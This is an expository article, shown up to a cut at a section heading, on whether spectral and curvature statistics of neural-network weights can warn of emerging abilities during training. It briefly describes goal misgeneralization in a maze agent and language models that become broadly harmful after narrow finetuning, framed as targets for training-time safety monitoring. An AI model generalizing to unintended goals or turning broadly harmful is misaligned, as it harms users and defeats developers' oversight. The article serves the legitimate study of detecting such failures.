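# Spectral and curvature statistics of neural-network weights as early signals of emerging capabilities

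## What an early signal from the weights would have to do

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Researchers calculate spectral and curvature statistics from these weights. A spectral statistic summarizes the internal structure of a table of weights, and a curvature statistic summarizes how fast the network's error grows when the weights change slightly. Some researchers think that these statistics shift before the network's behavior does, and that tracking them during training could reveal a new ability, or a badly learned one, while it is still forming.

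Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network examples, sums up its mistakes in one number, the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Each round of adjustment is a step, and a run consists of thousands or millions of steps. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used in training, and test accuracy is the share on examples kept out of training. Most weights are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. If a matrix has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, its output depends mostly on a few directions of the input.

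### Grokking and misgeneralization

The standard example of a late change is a network learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, you subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 makes 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs for about 10,000 steps before its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

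Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking* and reported a longer wait. On division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training, their network got nearly all the training answers right before step 1,000 but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the rest. They had switched off weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero, to show how late the rise in test accuracy can come. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. In one of their tasks, with 25 to 30 percent of the table available for training, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

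Experimenters can control how pronounced grokking is, which makes it convenient to study but a doubtful stand-in for the training of a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that language-model pretraining differs from grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings carry over.

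The network changes a good deal during the flat stretch before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the finished network and found that it adds by turning numbers into rotations of a circle at five particular frequencies. They then recalculated the loss throughout the training run, once with only those five frequencies and once without them. Both curves moved steadily before test accuracy jumped. By their account, the network first memorizes, then builds the general method alongside the memorized answers, and finally loses the memorized part under weight decay, which is when the jump comes. They could measure the earlier changes only because they already knew the finished mechanism, and Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all demonstrations of internal precursors are retrospective in this way. A weight statistic would have to detect the same changes without that knowledge.

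A network can also learn a skill on schedule but use it to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner and ignored it. They had intended the agent to learn "go to the cheese", but its behavior fit "go to the corner". This is misgeneralization, in which an agent does well in training but follows an unintended rule in new situations. As long as the cheese stays in the corner, both rules earn the same reward, so no training curve can distinguish them. In a similar game with a coin, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels, which is an easy fix for anyone who already suspects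 the problem. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) later tracked the geometry of the solution through training in a similar cheese-and-corner world.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Both examples concern one network as it trains. Much of the literature on emergent abilities instead compares separately trained models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Here we are concerned with sudden changes within a single training run. We use "transition" to mean a change in what a model can do, or in how it does it, that is fast compared with the training before and after it.

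The best-known objection to emergence targets the first meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability *p*, and the score counts an answer only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, then

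accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

If an answer is five tokens long, raising *p*, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. The accuracy curve looks like a sudden jump even though the model improved steadily. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Small test sets can also hide low but real accuracy, since a test of 100 questions cannot register an accuracy of half a percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smaller models in the GPT-3 family scored above chance.

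The argument is about model sizes, but its arithmetic also applies to training steps, so it needs an answer here too. Grokking provides one, because the test loss is a continuous score and it also stays high for thousands of steps before it falls. Language models provide more evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that intermediate checkpoints did no better than guessing on multiple-choice exams until the pretraining loss dropped below a threshold, and this held for two continuous scores as well as for accuracy. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss on each example along separate directions of weight change. Some groups of examples, such as particular grammatical constructions, showed sudden drops in a part of their loss while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. The survey *Emergent Abilities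 in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that runs differing only in their random seed can fall into two distinct groups of results.

Barez and colleagues explain that the overall loss can still decline smoothly when a model learns many separate skills abruptly, if the data require some of those skills more often than others.

The debate leaves two practical demands that an early signal from the weights must meet. It must move before a graded score on the same questions does, not just before exact-match accuracy, because otherwise a better choice of score would have shown the change just as early. It must also add to what the pretraining loss already shows, because the threshold result, which supports the view that the jump is real, ties the jump to the value of that loss, and every training run already records it.

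### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

A signal leads a transition if it changes beforehand, coincides with it if it changes at the same time, and lags it if it changes afterward. Only a leading signal gives advance warning. To tell which kind a statistic is, a researcher has to choose how to define both the start of the transition and the moment of the alarm.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, set out the choices unusually clearly. They track the probabilities that a network assigns to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples, and measure how poorly a simple linear model fits the changes in those probabilities over a short window of steps. The alarm sounds when that misfit exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They define onset as the first step at which test accuracy passes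 99 percent. This strict definition slightly favors the alarm, because an alarm that sounds when test accuracy has already reached 60 percent and is still rising counts as early.

Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the transition it predicts. The hit rate is the share of transitions that the alarm catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs or windows without a transition in which the alarm fires anyway. Researchers have to report all three together, because lowering the threshold lengthens the lead time but causes more false alarms. An alarm that fires at step one of every run has a perfect hit rate and the longest possible lead time. Researchers also usually average lead time over the hits alone, as Wang and colleagues do, so a rule that misses most transitions can still have a long average lead time. If they save a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, they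 can't establish a lead of 200.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of runs or windows in which a transition occurs. If 10 of 1,000 windows precede a transition, an alarm with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will fire correctly 8 times and falsely about 50 times, so roughly one alarm in seven is genuine. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, 5 of 17 runs grokked, a base rate of about 0.29. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a much smaller share of alarms would be genuine in a setting where transitions were rare.

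Many papers report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a transition gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing statistics because it needs no threshold, but a monitor's operator has to pick one, and AUROC doesn't show how well the monitor would perform at that threshold. It can also be high for a signal that gives no advance warning, for instance if the score is computed from the whole run, including the part after the transition.

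A signal that coincides with a change in behavior is still useful if it takes less work to measure than the behavior itself. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) study language models that become broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Their monitor uses activations, the values that pass through a network as it processes an input, rather than weights. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the point where misbehavior crossed a set level. That count combines early and coincident alarms, which is acceptable for their purpose because the monitor is meant to help an operator decide when to run a full behavioral test.

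### The cheap rivals

A statistic can change before a transition, with few false alarms, and still be unnecessary if simpler measurements give the same warning. Every run logs its loss, and the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, takes almost no computation to record. If a test set for the ability exists, scoring a few hundred questions at each checkpoint is usually feasible too. A Hessian eigenvalue or a full set of singular values takes more computation than any logged scalar, so it is worth computing only if it improves on these measurements.

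Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, give an example of an elaborate method failing this comparison. They trained transformers on modular addition and tried to predict spikes in the training loss. Their method, which treats the recent loss history as a moving point and estimates the dimension of the shape it traces, predicted 22 of 23 spikes. They also tested roughness, the typical size of the jumps between successive values of the log loss relative to its overall spread. Roughness predicted all 23, and both methods gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Without the roughness test, the results would have looked like strong evidence for the dimension estimate. A loss spike is not a new ability, so the comparison does not settle anything about grokking.

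For grokking, the main alternative signal is the weight norm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that norm signals remain strong indicators of whether a run will grok, and claim that their own measure is better only at finding the sensitive windows within a run.

### What a monitor would be for

A monitor is worth running only if someone would act differently when it raises an alarm. The mildest response is to keep an extra checkpoint, which uses storage. Running a set of behavioral evaluations takes computing time and staff time. Pausing a large run is expensive, and so is returning to an earlier checkpoint and retraining from there. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for saving checkpoints could be far too high for pausing or restarting a run. The harm from a miss also varies. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on forecasting which texts a model will memorize, where a miss means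 training a full model that leaks the text and a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute. It makes sense to tolerate many false alarms in that case.

The safety argument for monitoring training is that problems can be addressed before the model is finished, rather than found in an audit and repaired afterward. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens the after-the-fact approach to an autopsy and argues for watching for precursors of unsafe behavior while the training can still be changed. According to Barez and colleagues, this would involve choosing a quantity to track, setting its acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, intervening when a breach occurs, and testing the model again afterward. Separate studies have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole loop at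 scale.

For many of these purposes, a direct test of the dangerous ability would be better, but someone has to think of the ability first. A large language model could acquire abilities that nobody has thought to test for, or learn rules that differ from the intended ones only in situations nobody has tried. A statistic of the weights can be computed without test questions or a theory of the mechanism that will emerge. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) presents this advantage in its subtitle, which describes monitoring the change from memorization to generalization "without Test".

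This generality is also a limitation, because a number that refers to no particular ability cannot show which ability has changed or whether the change is welcome or dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues had a similar problem even with activation directions they had chosen for their relevance to safety. In a matched comparison, harmless finetuning also moved the activations substantially, and only the pattern across all seven directions separated the dangerous runs from the benign ones.

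## How the statistics are defined and computed

Singular values and tail exponents depend only on the weights, so anyone with a checkpoint file can compute them. Curvature and degeneracy describe how the loss changes around the weights, so computing them requires examples to measure the loss on, and usually gradients as well. Activation statistics require inputs to run through the network. The lab that trains a model has all of these, but an outsider who downloads it often has only the weights.

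Most of the statistics also require settings, such as a cut-off or a step size. Changing these settings can alter some of the statistics as much as training does, so two papers that report the same statistic may not have measured the same thing.

### Hessian eigenvalues and sharpness

Think of the loss as the height of a landscape whose horizontal coordinates are the weights. The gradient, *g*, lists the slope in the direction of each weight. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives, which record how each slope changes as each weight moves. For a small move *δ* away from the current weights *θ*,

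L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions whose curvature effects on the loss add without interacting, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. Moving a distance *r* along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 adds 5*r*² to the change in loss due to the slope. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue.

Sharpness limits the learning rate a network can train with. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½*hw*², which has curvature *h*. A gradient step with learning rate *η* turns *w* into (1 − *ηh*)*w*. If *ηh* is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Plain gradient descent is therefore stable only while the sharpness stays below 2/*η*.

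A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers work with Hessian-vector products instead of writing out the full matrix. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in direction *v*. Automatic differentiation software computes it by taking the dot product of the gradient with *v* and differentiating the result.

Power iteration is the simplest way to compute the sharpness from these products. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by *H* and rescales the result to length one. Each multiplication stretches the most strongly curved direction more than the others, so the vector gradually turns toward that direction, and the final stretching factor is the eigenvalue. This is the eigenvalue of largest absolute size, which can be negative if the landscape curves steeply downward in some direction.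 Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently. It keeps the successive vectors, makes them perpendicular to one another, and summarizes how *H* acts on them in a small matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix approximate several of the most extreme eigenvalues of *H* in a single run.

Both methods need data and second derivatives, and their results depend on the batch of examples used to compute the loss. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that the solvers can take hundreds of iterations and may fail to converge. They also point out that the relevant matrix depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales the step for each weight separately, so its stability depends on the eigenvalues of a rescaled Hessian, *P*^(−1/2) *H* *P*^(−1/2), where *P* contains the scaling factors. These "preconditioned"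 eigenvalues can change when the scaling factors change, even if the loss landscape does not.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues propose a substitute that avoids second derivatives. Take the direction *Δθ* in which the optimizer is about to move, and find the smallest learning rate *η*_c at which that move would raise the loss:

η_c = smallest η > 0 with L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ).

Critical sharpness is 2/*η*_c, where *η*_c is the critical learning rate. To find it, the program starts from a guess and doubles the learning rate until the loss rises above its current value, or halves it until the loss falls below. For example, if the loss is lower at 0.2 but higher at 0.4, the critical rate lies between the two. The program then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing until the two ends are within about 6 percent of each other. A critical rate of 0.3 gives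 a critical sharpness of about 6.7. Once the optimizer has supplied the direction, the search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

When the loss is roughly quadratic and the optimizer is plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. It therefore equals the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, only when the gradient lies entirely in the direction of highest curvature. For example, if the curvatures are 100 and 1 and a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in the high-curvature direction, the sharpness is 100 but the critical sharpness is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. Critical sharpness can rise because the curvature increases or because the gradient turns toward the high-curvature direction.

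This difference can affect when an alarm goes off. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers using the whole training set at every step, sharpness climbed steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant for a while and then jumped. With small batches, both rose gradually from the start.

### The commutator defect

The commutator defect also avoids computing the Hessian, by checking whether the order of two training steps matters. In the version that Xu (2026) uses in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the program draws two small batches of training examples, A and B. From the same starting weights, it takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, which leads to weights *θ*_AB. It goes back and takes the steps in the opposite order, which leads to *θ*_BA. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by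 the sizes of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. Any gap comes from the first step changing the gradient that the second step uses, and the Hessian describes that change. For a small step size,

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where *H*_A and *H*_B are the Hessians of the loss on each batch. One measurement takes four rounds of computing a loss and its gradient. Xu repeats it with five fresh pairs of batches and reports the median, because a single pair gives a noisy result.

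The defect depends on curvature, on how much the two batches disagree, and on the size of the gradients. Two identical batches give a defect of zero however curved the landscape is. If both gradients shrink by half while the Hessians stay the same, the numerator of *D* halves and the denominator falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. Gradients generally shrink as a network finishes fitting its training data, which is also when the wait for grokking begins. A rising defect is therefore more convincing evidence of changing curvature if the paper also plots the gradient norms.

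### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

A solution is degenerate if the weights can move in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy using the volume of the set of weights near a local minimum *w*₀ whose loss is within a tolerance *ε* of the minimum. Specifically, it measures how fast this volume shrinks as *ε* shrinks.

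With a single weight and the loss *w*², the weights whose loss is at most a tolerance *ε* run from −√*ε* to √*ε*, an interval of length 2*ε*^(1/2). With the loss *w*⁴, the interval has length 2*ε*^(1/4). If *ε* falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs). The more degenerate solution has the lower LLC because its interval shrinks more slowly as *ε* falls.

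The Hessian does not capture this difference properly. The second derivative of *w*² is 2, while that of *w*⁴ is 12*w*², which is zero at the minimum. The second derivative is also zero for a weight that has no effect on the loss. Counting zero eigenvalues therefore treats the *w*⁴ direction and the unused direction as equally flat, although they contribute 1/4 and 0 to the LLC.

For a network with many weights, the general law is

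V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where *V* is the volume, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that usually receives less attention. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this law from earlier statistical theory to individual solutions of a neural network. They also read it as a description length. Once the tolerance is small, halving it again costs about LLC more bits to specify the set of acceptable weights.

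*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works through several cases with more than one weight. If each term of the loss depends on a different weight, the terms' contributions to the LLC add up. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂² with a third, unused weight also has an LLC of 1, so different shapes can have the same LLC. The loss *aw*₁² + *bw*₂² + *cw*₃² has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive *a*, *b* and *c*, so making a valley a hundred times steeper multiplies the sharpness by a hundred but leaves the LLC unchanged.

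The LLC and Hessian curvature can also move in opposite directions in a real network. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input, and divided the training into stages at the plateaus of its LLC curve. Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries between stages, and for part of the training the LLC rose while the curvature fell. This shows that the two measure different things, but not that the LLC is the better detector, since the boundaries were defined using the LLC.

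### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around the solution at random, with a preference for low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at *w*₀).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *β*, which is set to 1/log *n* as standard, controls how strongly the wandering favors low loss. In a more degenerate landscape, the weights can wander farther before the loss rises, so the estimate is lower.

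In theory, the wandering weights should follow a probability distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

The second term pulls the weights back toward *w*₀ with strength *γ*, which keeps them from drifting to another solution. A hand calculation confirms that the estimator works for the simple losses above. With the loss *w*² and no pull, the distribution is a bell curve on which *w*² averages 1/(2*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives 1/2. The same calculation with *w*⁴ gives 1/4.

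To produce the wandering, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step, the program draws a small batch of examples and changes the weights by

Δw = (s/2) × [γ(w₀ − w) − nβ∇L_batch(w)] + noise,

where *s* is the step size and the noise is random, with variance *s* for each weight. A sequence of such steps is a chain. The program discards the early steps of each chain, when the average loss is still rising, and averages the rest. It needs the weights, the data and a gradient at every step.

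If the step size is too small, the chain does not have time to explore, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation fails. If the pull is too weak, the chain can escape to a region where the loss is lower than at the start, which can even make the estimate negative.

A strong pull also distorts the estimate. For the loss *w*², the pull changes the result from 1/2 to *nβ*/(2*nβ* + *γ*). If *γ* equals 2*nβ*, the estimate is 1/4, the same as for *w*⁴ without the pull. The distortion is smaller in a steep valley than in a shallow one, so the estimated LLC can vary with curvature even though the true LLC does not.

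*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports LLC estimates for one trained model at different values of *γ*, and the estimate changed in proportion to the logarithm of *γ*. The paper recommends keeping the settings fixed in any comparison. This is difficult across a whole training run because, as Hoogland and colleagues found, settings that behave well on the finished network can fail on early checkpoints. A common remedy is to search for settings that work on several checkpoints at once. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) did this for a closely related sampling method, then inspected the loss along the chains at every checkpoint.

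Published settings for estimating the LLC vary widely. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint for their language model, and 10 chains of 5,000 steps for their regression model, discarding the first 1,000. They also replaced *n*/log *n* in the formula with a value based on the batch size, and reused the same random noise at every checkpoint to get a smoother curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes 8 chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. An LLC of 50 in one paper and 80 in another is therefore weak evidence about which network is simpler.

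The best check on the sampler comes from deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs have been derived mathematically. These networks multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function in between. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five sampling methods on such networks, with up to about 100 million weights. Every method was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD came close to the exact value, many of its chains also broke down. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate.

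In that test, plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate solutions but gave estimates that were too low at highly degenerate ones. This is the test's most troubling result for monitoring, because if a network moved from a less degenerate solution to a highly degenerate one during training, the estimated drop would be larger than the true one.

The definition of the LLC also assumes a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they describe why this works as an open problem. No theorem guarantees that the sampler converges in landscapes like these. The estimated LLC at an intermediate checkpoint is therefore best treated as a reproducible measurement of how fast the loss rises under a particular kind of noise.

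### Rank and conditioning of a weight matrix

The statistics of size and rank are much easier to compute. A standard routine, the singular value decomposition, returns the singular values of a weight matrix, *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. It requires no data, gradients or settings.

The effective rank measures how many directions the matrix really uses. If *p*ᵢ is each singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, the spectral entropy of the weights is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and the effective rank is *e* raised to that entropy. A matrix with five equal singular values has an effective rank of 5, and a matrix with one dominant singular value has an effective rank near 1. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, Σ*σ*ᵢ²/*σ*₁². The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

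Suppose that a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and 1, and that training raises the middle one to 3.

| Statistic | Singular values (4, 1, 1) | Singular values (4, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Stable rank | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| Condition number | 4 | 4 |
| Weight norm | 4.24 | 5.10 |

The matrix's second singular value has grown substantially. This raises stable rank by 44 percent and effective rank by 11 percent, but the condition number stays the same because it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. Of the three statistics, only stable rank would trigger an alarm set at a 25 percent change.

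When the smallest singular value is close to zero, the condition number can change greatly even though the matrix's effect on its inputs barely changes. If the singular values go from (4, 3, 0.01) to (4, 3, 0.001), the condition number rises from 400 to 4,000, while the effective rank falls only from 2.00 to 1.98.

The weight norm, the easily computed alternative from the previous section, also rises in the table, by 20 percent. The norm and the ranks move together here, but the norm can change while the ranks stay the same. For example, doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves the effective rank, the stable rank and the condition number unchanged. A researcher therefore has to compare a rank statistic with the norm over the same run to find out whether it provides information that the norm doesn't.

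Definitions of effective rank also differ. Some compute the shares from squared singular values, which gives the large ones more influence. With squared values, the effective rank in the example rises from 1.53 to 2.21, an increase of 44 percent, compared with 11 percent without squaring.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Tail statistics describe the shape of the whole spectrum rather than the number of directions in use. They start from the correlation matrix of a layer. For a weight matrix *W* with *N* rows and *M* columns, where *N* is at least as large as *M*, it is

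X = WᵀW / N.

The eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N* are the squared singular values of *W* divided by *N*. A histogram of them shows whether a few directions are far stronger than the rest.

To recognize learned structure, one has to know what the histogram would look like without any. If the entries of *W* are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance *v*, and the matrix is large, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. With *Q* = *N*/*M*, they lie between two edges,

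λ₋ = v(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = v(1 + 1/√Q)²,

and the density between the edges is

ρ(λ) = Q/(2πv) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ.

A square random matrix with variance 1 has eigenvalues between 0 and 4. A freshly initialized layer has a similar spectrum. As training builds structure, some eigenvalues typically move past the upper edge, and the histogram develops a long right tail.

### The tail exponent and its cut-off

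The tail exponent α describes how quickly that tail thins out, assuming its density follows a power law proportional to *λ*^(−α). Doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by eight when α is 3 but only by four when α is 2, so a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

A power law rarely holds for the small values in a data set, so the fit needs a cut-off *x*_min below which it ignores everything. Given the cut-off, the standard estimate comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*:

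α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min),

where the sum runs over the *n* eigenvalues at or above the cut-off. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable.

The choice of cut-off can change α enough to decide the conclusion, even though the matrix stays the same. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the cut-off at 1, the logarithms of their ratios to the cut-off sum to 6 ln 2 ≈ 4.16, so α = 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96. With the cut-off at 2, only three eigenvalues remain and the sum is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08, so α = 1 + 3/2.08 ≈ 2.44.

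Some authors treat an α of 2 as a critical value. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) link an α above 5 or 6 to layers that are still close to random and an α of 2 to layers that generalize best, and they interpret values below 2 as overfitting. The four eigenvalues would then indicate an overfitted layer with one cut-off and a healthy layer with the other.

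With so few eigenvalues, neither estimate is reliable. Clauset and colleagues give the standard error as roughly (α − 1)/√*n*, which is about 0.5 for the first fit and 0.8 for the second. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, but only a small fraction may lie in the tail. If 50 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off and α is 2, the standard error is still 0.14.

Researchers normally let a program choose the cut-off. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin developed, tries different cut-offs and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that the fit is still very sensitive to the cut-off. During training, the best cut-off can jump from one checkpoint to the next, which can make α jump without a comparable change in the spectrum. Plotting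 the chosen cut-off next to α would show when this happens.

Other studies fix the number of eigenvalues in the tail and use a slightly different formula. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* by Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) leaves the threshold eigenvalue out of the count *n*. For the four eigenvalues above, this formula gives 1.72 with the threshold at 1 and 1.96 with it at 2, both below the critical value. Counting one eigenvalue more or less makes little difference in a tail with hundreds of them.

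The formula gives a value of α even when the data don't follow a power law, so α alone doesn't show that they do. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether a power law is a plausible fit and comparing it with other heavy-tailed distributions. Prakash and Martin found it very hard to fit the tail reliably in their modular-addition network, and recommend looking at the histograms directly.

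### The bias from a matrix's shape

The Marchenko–Pastur edges depend on *Q*, the ratio of rows to columns, which biases comparisons between layers of different shapes. With variance 1, a random 512 × 512 matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 4, while a random 512 × 100 matrix has eigenvalues between about 0.31 and 2.08. The elongated matrix therefore has a narrower spectrum even before training. Eigenvalues bunched just above the cut-off contribute small logarithms to the formula for α, which makes α high.

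Hu and colleagues give the example of the last layer of a standard image classifier, which has this 512 × 100 shape. A conventional fit can make the layer look poorly trained when it is not. Their correction, FARMS, slides a window over the matrix to cut it into overlapping blocks that all have the same ratio of rows to columns. It then computes each block's eigenvalues and fits α to the combined set. Using the same ratio for every layer makes the layers comparable. The method adds two settings, the window size and the number of blocks.

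Hu and colleagues support the correction mainly with practical results. In one experiment, they removed 80 percent of the weights in the language model LLaMA-7B, using α to decide how many to remove from each layer. Correcting α reduced the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 96 to 79. This is good evidence that the correction helps when comparing layers, but the experiment does not test whether the corrected α gives earlier warnings. A layer keeps its shape throughout training, so the bias should matter less for detecting a change in its α than for judging whether α has crossed a fixed threshold such as 2.

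### Correlation traps

A correlation trap is a large eigenvalue that should not be there after the weights have been put in random order. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, give the procedure:

1. Take the weight matrix of one layer and shuffle its entries at random.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix's correlation matrix.
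3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the bulk of these eigenvalues.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge by more than chance would explain in a matrix of that size.

The procedure needs only the weights. Because the count varies from one shuffle to the next, Prakash and Martin repeat it 50 times.

Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their exact values, so the average number of traps can depend only on those values. Despite the name, a trap is therefore not a sign of correlations between neighboring weights. Possible causes include a nonzero average weight and a small number of unusually large weights.

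Prakash and Martin tested both explanations on a network that had lost its ability to generalize and had about 38 traps in all. Subtracting each layer's average weight left 36. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each trap in that layer, left 23. They conclude that a few large weights don't fully explain the traps. But removing so few weights eliminated 40 percent of the traps, and other large weights may account for some of the rest. A simple measure of how extreme the weights are, such as kurtosis, is therefore a natural alternative to the trap count. In their experiments, the trap count tracked the loss of generalization in both a language-model setting and modular addition, while kurtosis tracked it only in the language-model setting.

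To rank traps by influence, Prakash and Martin suppress each one, undo the shuffle, and measure how much the network's outputs change on random inputs, so the ranking still needs no real data. Traps are not always harmful, and finding out whether one helps or hurts requires labeled test examples.

A trap's large stray eigenvalue disturbs the power-law fit used to estimate the tail exponent α, so the two statistics are not independent signals. *SETOL* (2025), the main theoretical work behind both, recommends avoiding or removing traps before applying the theory. In one of its experiments, a learning rate far above normal pushed α below 2 and reduced accuracy, and a trap appeared at the same setting. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the average α fell below 2 only after the first trap had formed, and attributes the delay to the trap's effect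 on the fit. The order in which the two statistics change may therefore depend on the fitting procedure as well as the network.

### Spectra of activations

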